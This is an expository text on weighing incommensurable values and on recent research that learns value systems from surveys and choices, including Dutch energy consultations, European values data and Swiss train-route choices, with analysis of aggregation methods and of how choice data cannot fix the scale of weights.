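Suppose an agent can carry rubbish to a distant bin, walk past it, or leave it beside the nearest lamppost. In an invented scoring, carrying it to the bin has impacts of 1 on civility and 0 on timeliness, walking past has 0 and 1, and leaving it by the lamppost has 0.4 on both. If civility has a share $p$ of the total weight, the three options score $p$, $1-p$ and 0.4. The larger of $p$ and $1-p$ is always at least 0.5, so the lamppost option never scores highest. This is also true with infinite weights, because the same algebra applies to them.

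Yet neither alternative beats the lamppost under every weighting. The lamppost scores higher than carrying the rubbish to the bin when $p$ is below 0.4, and higher than walking past when $p$ is above 0.6. If the two values are unranked, an agent therefore permits the lamppost if it permits every option that no single alternative beats under all weightings, but not if it permits only options that are best under at least one weighting.

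The argument for the stricter rule is stronger if one of the weightings is correct and nobody knows which. Choosing the lamppost is then certainly a mistake, though it is unclear which alternative would have been better. Tossing a coin between the bin and walking past would also be better on average than choosing the lamppost, with an expected impact of 0.5 on each value.

Someone may still prefer the lamppost because it neglects neither value. Several other methods support that choice:

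| Method | Bin | Walk past | Lamppost | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civility first, timeliness to break ties | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0.4, 0.4) | Bin |
| Plus labels, with either value first | + on civility | + on timeliness | + on both | Lamppost |
| Product of the impacts | 0 | 0 | 0.16 | Lamppost |
| Sum of squared shortfalls from 1 (lower is better) | 1 | 1 | 0.72 | Lamppost |

Any positive impact gets a plus, so the labels would still favour the lamppost if its impact on each value were only 0.01. The product has a similar flaw, since 0.01 × 0.01 is still more than 0. The squared shortfalls, however, would total about 1.96, and the lamppost would lose.

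Preferring balance is therefore compatible with a common scale, but it requires giving up the assumption that each further unit of a value is worth as much as the last. If each value contributes the square root of its impact, the lamppost scores about 1.26 and the other options score 1 each, and all the contributions are still in the same unit.

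## Impacts and weights learned from people's choices, 2022 to 2026

In most of the models so far, a designer makes up the impacts and weights, sometimes warning that they are only illustrations. Some recent work instead estimates them from surveys and people's choices. This requires combining the answers of people who disagree, or inferring amounts from choices that show only which option someone took.

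### One value system for many people

In 2022, Lera-Leri and colleagues proposed a method for merging many value systems into one. Each person or country supplies two sets of numbers. The first set contains judgements from −1 to 1 of performing and not performing each action, as in Serramia and colleagues' model. The second contains preferences from 0 to 1 between pairs of values, where 0.5 means indifference. For each set, the method looks for the consensus numbers $s_j$ that minimise this distance:

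$$\left[\sum_i w_i \sum_j |x_{ij}-s_j|^p\right]^{1/p}$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the $j$-th number supplied by person $i$, and $w_i$ is that person's influence. Lera-Leri and colleagues show that this is a regression problem, so standard software for fitting numbers to data can solve it.

The parameter $p$ determines how heavily large disagreements count. Suppose five people with equal influence judge an action at 0, 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 1. With $p=1$ the consensus is the median, 0.1. With $p=2$ it is the mean, 0.26. With $p=\infty$ only the largest disagreement counts, so the consensus is 0.5, halfway between the extremes. Lera-Leri and colleagues call $p=1$ utilitarian, because it favours the majority, and $p=\infty$ egalitarian, because it protects whoever is furthest from the consensus. All settings rely on the assumption that one person's 0.5 means the same as another's.

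*Aggregating value systems for decision support* (Lera-Leri, Liscio and colleagues, 2024) applies the method to 34 European countries, using the same survey questions on religion, homosexual couples and divorce as Serramia and colleagues. The table shows part of the consensus when each country's influence is proportional to its population. The last column, which isn't in the paper, applies Serramia and colleagues' weighted sum to the other figures, weighting religion by the preference for it and permissiveness by the remainder.

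| $p$ | Preference for religion | Religion's judgement of adoption | Permissiveness's judgement of adoption | Score for permitting adoption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.444 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 0.11 |
| 2 | 0.495 | −0.128 | 0.059 | −0.03 |
| 3 | 0.521 | −0.154 | 0.015 | −0.07 |
| ∞ | 0.580 | −0.148 | −0.077 | −0.12 |

The choice of $p$ therefore determines whether Europe would permit homosexual couples to adopt. It also determines which value ranks first, since religion overtakes permissiveness between $p=2$ and $p=3$. In the egalitarian case, population has no effect, and the preference for religion is 0.58, halfway between the Czech Republic's 0.22 and Georgia's 0.94.

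At both ends of the range, the formula can also have more than one solution. If all 34 countries have equal influence and $p=1$, any preference for religion between Lithuania's 0.48 and Russia's 0.51 minimises the distance. Lera-Leri and colleagues report 0.504 and conclude that religion ranks above permissiveness, but 0.49 would fit equally well and reverse the ranking.

The egalitarian case is similar. The largest disagreement is over adoption, whose score for permissiveness is −0.85 in Azerbaijan and 0.70 in Iceland. The consensus score of divorce for permissiveness can then be anywhere from 0 to 0.3 without increasing the largest disagreement. This probably explains why the 2022 paper reports 0.234 and the journal version reports 0.159.

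### Energy policy in a Dutch municipality

The journal version also uses data from a public consultation. In 2020, the municipality of Súdwest-Fryslân asked residents to divide 100 points among six energy policies and explain their choices. The designers of the consultation found five common values in the explanations: cost-effectiveness, nature and landscape, leadership, cooperation and self-determination. Lera-Leri and colleagues use 795 individual value systems, which they estimate with an existing method.

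The method starts with a table of ones and zeros that records which values are relevant to which policies, and adjusts it to fit each resident's explanations. A value's importance is the total points the resident gave to the policies it is relevant to. In the paper's example, a resident gives the six policies 30, 40, 10, 20, 0 and 0 points. Nature is relevant to the first, second, fourth and fifth, so it scores 30 + 40 + 20 + 0 = 90. Cost-effectiveness scores 100, and self-determination scores 70. Leadership and cooperation tie at 80, and cooperation ranks higher because the resident mentions it in the explanations but not leadership.

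This favors values that are relevant to many policies. The initial table marks cost-effectiveness as relevant to all six policies, so it starts with 100 points from every resident, however the resident divides the points among them. Only the adjustments can lower its score. Some of its lead may therefore come from the table rather than from the residents.

The consensus gives each value an average position, where 1 is the highest.

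| $p$ | Cost-effectiveness | Nature | Leadership | Cooperation | Self-determination |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 2.14 | 2.53 | 2.90 | 2.90 | 2.91 |
| 10 | 2.74 | 2.89 | 2.99 | 3.00 | 2.99 |
| ∞ | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

The egalitarian consensus does not rank any value above another. Position 3 is halfway between first and last, so a value ends up there if at least one resident ranks it first and another ranks it last. In a large group this is likely to happen to every value, and the rankings of the other 793 residents then make no difference.

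The consensus on which values are relevant to which policies is also uninformative at both extremes of $p$. With $p=1$ every entry is 0, because no value is relevant to any one policy for more than half the residents, and with $p=\infty$ every entry is 0.5. Only the mean is informative. For example, 45.2% of residents connect leadership with the policy in which the municipality takes charge, and 39.6% connect self-determination with the policy in which residents do the work themselves. These entries have no sign, so they can't show that a policy demotes a value.

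Lera-Leri and colleagues advise decision-makers to check the trade-offs of each setting. Moving from $p=1$ to $p=\infty$ reduces the largest gap between a resident's ranking and the consensus from 3 positions to 2, while the average gap grows by up to 8%. For the table of relevant values, the largest gap halves but the average gap becomes seven times as large.

### A consensus that nobody shares

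Abia, Serramia and Alonso (2025), in *Finding our common moral values*, object that the 2022 paper, which Serramia co-wrote, doesn't study the formal properties of its method. The journal version says earlier research had examined such properties for the distance function, including anonymity, which means that it doesn't matter who holds which opinion. But a value system has two parts, and good properties for each part don't guarantee good properties for the whole.

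In an invented example of what can go wrong, Maria and Tom are again considering a camera in their hallway. Maria thinks it would deter a few burglars but intrude on her privacy. Tom thinks burglars would hack it, but that it would stop the neighbours from reading his post.

| | Weight of security | Weight of privacy | Camera's impact on security | Camera's impact on privacy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
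| Maria | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | −1 | 0.08 |
| Tom | 0.1 | 0.9 | −1 | 0.2 | 0.08 |
| Mean | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

Both tenants want the camera, but their consensus value system rejects it. This happens because the method averages the weights and impacts separately, and the product of two averages doesn't generally equal the average of the products.

Abia and colleagues discuss a related problem in which two people both rank security first, but one thinks it requires widespread gun ownership and the other strict gun control. The consensus still ranks security first, but its interpretation of security may match neither person's. They therefore recommend combining personal interpretations only when these differ slightly. They also suggest choosing the consensus whose decisions are closest to those of the individual value systems. In the hallway example, such a method would lead to installing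 the camera.

One reason to seek a consensus is that few people take part in public decisions. Abia and colleagues mention that only about 6.5% of the population of Paris took part in the city's participatory budget in 2023. A value system that represents everyone could help correct the bias in the participants' votes, but only if it leads to decisions like those the other residents would make.

### Learning from choices between trains

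Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences*, infer weights from people's choices instead of asking about their values directly in a survey. They use a Swiss dataset in which 388 people each chose between two train routes nine times, for a total of 3,492 choices. The routes differ in travel time, cost, number of changes and headway (the interval between trains).

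Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, rather than the travellers, give the model an initial ordering of the routes for each of three values: time efficiency, cost efficiency and comfort. They count a faster route as more time-efficient, a cheaper one as more cost-efficient, and one with both fewer changes and a shorter headway as more comfortable. If a route is better in only one of these last two respects, which happens in 28% of cases, they leave the comfort ordering to the program.

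The program then fits a function $A_v$ to each ordering, so that a route that ranks higher on a value gets a higher number. It does this with the Bradley-Terry model, which turns a difference between two numbers into a probability of preferring the first option:

$$P(e \text{ over } e') = \frac{\exp A_v(e)}{\exp A_v(e)+\exp A_v(e')}$$

Equal numbers give a probability of 50%, and a difference of 1 gives 73%. A traveller's overall score for a route is the weighted sum $\sum_v w_v A_v(e)$, with positive weights that sum to one. The same Bradley-Terry formula turns these scores into predicted choices.

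Travellers weigh values differently, so the program sorts them into groups and learns one set of weights for each group. It repeatedly assigns each traveller to the group whose weights best predict that person's choices, then adjusts the weights and the three functions, which are small neural networks, to improve the predictions and keep the groups distinct. If a function violates its ordering, the program increases a penalty until the function follows it again. To avoid settling on a mediocre solution, the program also keeps several candidate solutions and makes random changes to them.

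The model reproduces 80.7% of choices on average with one set of weights for everyone, and 84.5% with three groups. Guessing would reproduce about half. The table gives averages over ten runs.

| Group | Travellers | Time | Cost | Comfort | Choices reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.92 | 86.5% |
| 2 | 88 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.26 | 79.7% |
| 3 | 38 | 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.06 | 81.6% |

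The improvement from one group to three is about a third of a choice per traveller. Some improvement is expected, because the program puts each person in the group that suits them best.

The travellers' circumstances are better evidence that the groups are real, since the program didn't use them. Business travellers make up 23% of the second group but 9% of the whole sample, and it makes sense that they would pay to save time. Shoppers make up 16% of the third group and 8% of the sample, but in a group of 38 this is only about six people.

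The learned weights are harder to believe. With a single group of travellers, comfort gets a weight of about 0.99, and time and cost get almost none. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues suspect that this result comes from the cases in which they left comfort undefined. The model computes comfort from all four features of a route, including its price, so in those cases it can rate a route as comfortable because it is cheap. The weight on comfort would then include some of the travellers' concern about money.

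They also tried a network of the same design without requiring its parts to match the three values. It reproduced 96.4% of choices, and they conclude that people's preferences are more complex than a weighted sum of simple values. However, no two travellers compared the same pair of routes, so people with opposite tastes rarely contradicted each other directly, and a flexible function could partly fit both tastes. The 96.4% figure is therefore weak evidence that the travellers share a single scale.

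### Decisions with many steps

A 2026 follow-up by Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, extends the approach to sequences of actions. Each action in each state has a separate reward for every value, and a sequence's impact on a value is the sum of its actions' rewards for that value. The overall score is again a weighted sum, so weighting the rewards at each step gives the same result as weighting the totals at the end.

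The program first learns the rewards for each value from examples of which sequences serve that value better. It then learns each agent's weights from the sequences that the agent chooses. This second step uses inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the rewards that would make the observed behaviour the best available.

The same behaviour often fits many rewards. If an agent can choose a, b or c and always chooses a, an observer can't tell whether it prefers b or c. The program therefore learns each value's rewards from comparisons, which can include options that no agent would choose. But comparisons don't determine how much better one option is than another.

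The article tests the method on two simulated problems. In the first, agents fight fires, and the rewards for each value are especially hard to learn. In the second, agents choose routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's, and the weights are hard to learn because the values are correlated. If the fastest route usually also uses the least fuel, a driver who takes it could care about either speed or fuel use.

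The method assumes that agents choose by a weighted sum and that nobody wants to demote a value. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues acknowledge that the first assumption is strict, and they leave it to future work to study how well artificial agents of this kind can represent people's decisions.

### The same choices with different weights

The 2026 article illustrates its model with a driver who can go through the city or take the motorway. The city route has impacts of −1.8 on efficiency and −2.0 on sustainability, and the motorway has −2.1 and −1.2. With weights of 2 for efficiency and 1 for sustainability, the city totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues warn that such results depend on the units used, just as the rubbish totals changed when the designer switched from minutes to seconds.

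A program that learns the weights from choices would adjust them to the units, but as with Debreu's additive scores, doubling a value's impacts and halving its weight leaves every total the same. Requiring the weights to sum to one doesn't prevent this, because the program can rescale another value at the same time. The table describes the same driver in three ways.

| Weights of efficiency and sustainability | Impacts of the city route | Impacts of the motorway | City total | Motorway total |
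|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/3 and 1/3 | −1.8 and −2.0 | −2.1 and −1.2 | −1.87 | −1.80 |
| 1/2 and 1/2 | −2.4 and −1.33 | −2.8 and −0.8 | −1.87 | −1.80 |
| 1/3 and 2/3 | −3.6 and −1.0 | −4.2 and −0.6 | −1.87 | −1.80 |

Efficiency matters most to the driver in the first row and sustainability in the last, but all three rows predict the same choices with the same probabilities. Data about the driver's choices therefore can't show which row is right, and a weight has no meaning until something else fixes the scale of the impacts.

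The orderings for each value don't determine the unit of its impacts, because doubling all the impacts on a value leaves their order unchanged. Bradley-Terry probabilities could determine the unit if people sometimes gave conflicting answers about which option serves a value better. But that unit would measure how reliably people can tell two options apart. For example, everyone can see that a ticket for 20 francs is cheaper than one for 21, so the difference would count as very large even if nobody cared about a franc.

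A designer can fix the scale by convention, for example by giving the worst available route 0 and the best 1 on each value. The weight of efficiency then represents how much the driver cares about the difference between the slowest and fastest routes. Adding a much slower route widens that difference, so the weight has to rise even though the driver's attitude to time hasn't changed.

The rate at which a traveller would exchange minutes for francs doesn't depend on the scale, because it follows from the weights and impacts together. Comparisons between people who share the same impact functions don't depend on it either. For example, the second group of train passengers cares more about time relative to comfort than the first group does, no matter how the designer rescales time and comfort.

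The scale also affects whether any weights can reproduce a person's ranking. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues give an example with three abstract options, which could stand for the ways of dealing with rubbish in the lamppost example. Carrying the rubbish to the bin again scores 1 on civility and 0 on timeliness, and walking past scores 0 and 1. Someone prefers the bin to walking past, and walking past to the lamppost. If the lamppost has impacts of 0.3 and 0.3, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 reproduce this ranking, with totals of 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. If its impacts are 0.3 and 0.7, no weights do. The bin scores higher than walking past only if civility has the larger weight, but then the lamppost also scores higher than walking past.

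Both versions rank the three options the same way on each value. If no weights fit, the designer may therefore have chosen the wrong impacts, so the failure doesn't show that civility and timeliness lack a common scale. For this reason, the program in the train study adjusts the impacts and weights together. With this method, a single set of weights reproduced 80.7% of choices, compared with only 75.0% when Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues fixed the impacts first, though both methods matched the ordering for every value.

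### Choices that would count against a weighted sum

The program in the train study calculates weights with a formula that can only produce positive numbers summing to one, so it would return weights even if the travellers had chosen by tossing coins. Getting weights is therefore no evidence that time, cost and comfort share a common scale, because the model has that assumption built in.

A good fit is only slightly better evidence of a common scale. Suppose a traveller always takes the more comfortable train and considers the price only when two trains are equally comfortable. This traveller has no exchange rate between comfort and money, but a weight of 0.99 for comfort might still reproduce all nine choices. A poor fit is also ambiguous, because the 15.5% of choices that the three groups don't reproduce could be due to carelessness, badly chosen impacts or values that travellers couldn't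 compare.

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues mention that people's preferences may be incomplete because of incommensurable values. Their model can't represent this because it ranks every pair of routes. Travellers in its data can prefer one option or be indifferent, but can't say they are unable to compare the two.

Other data could count against the model. In the following patterns, the traveller repeats the same choices, so carelessness is unlikely to explain them.

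| Pattern of choices | What it counts against |
|---|---|
| The traveller takes train x over y, y over z, and z over x | Any single score |
| A small discount on x decides between x with and without the discount, but not between x and a very different train y | A single score with Bradley-Terry probabilities |
| The traveller prefers a fast, expensive train to a slow, cheap one when both are comfortable, but not when both are crowded | Adding separate contributions from time, cost and comfort |
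| The traveller chooses a balanced train over two extreme ones, although no weights give it the highest total | Fixed weights on the chosen impact scale |

The discount is the most useful test because it turns the small-improvement argument into a prediction. Suppose a traveller chooses x over y half the time, so the two have equal scores, and chooses x over full-price x 95% of the time when it costs a franc less. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the discounted x scores 2.94 higher than full-price x, and so also 2.94 higher than y. The traveller should then choose the discounted x over y 95% of the time as well, and the model is wrong if the true figure stays near 50%.

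That result alone wouldn't prove that the trains are incomparable. The traveller could have an exact but unknown ranking and make more mistakes when two trains differ in many ways, or "better" could be vague, as Broome thinks. To separate these explanations, researchers could let people say they can't compare two trains, then check whether more information or time to think changes that answer. If ignorance is the problem, better information should help people decide, and a one-franc discount should then sometimes change their choice.
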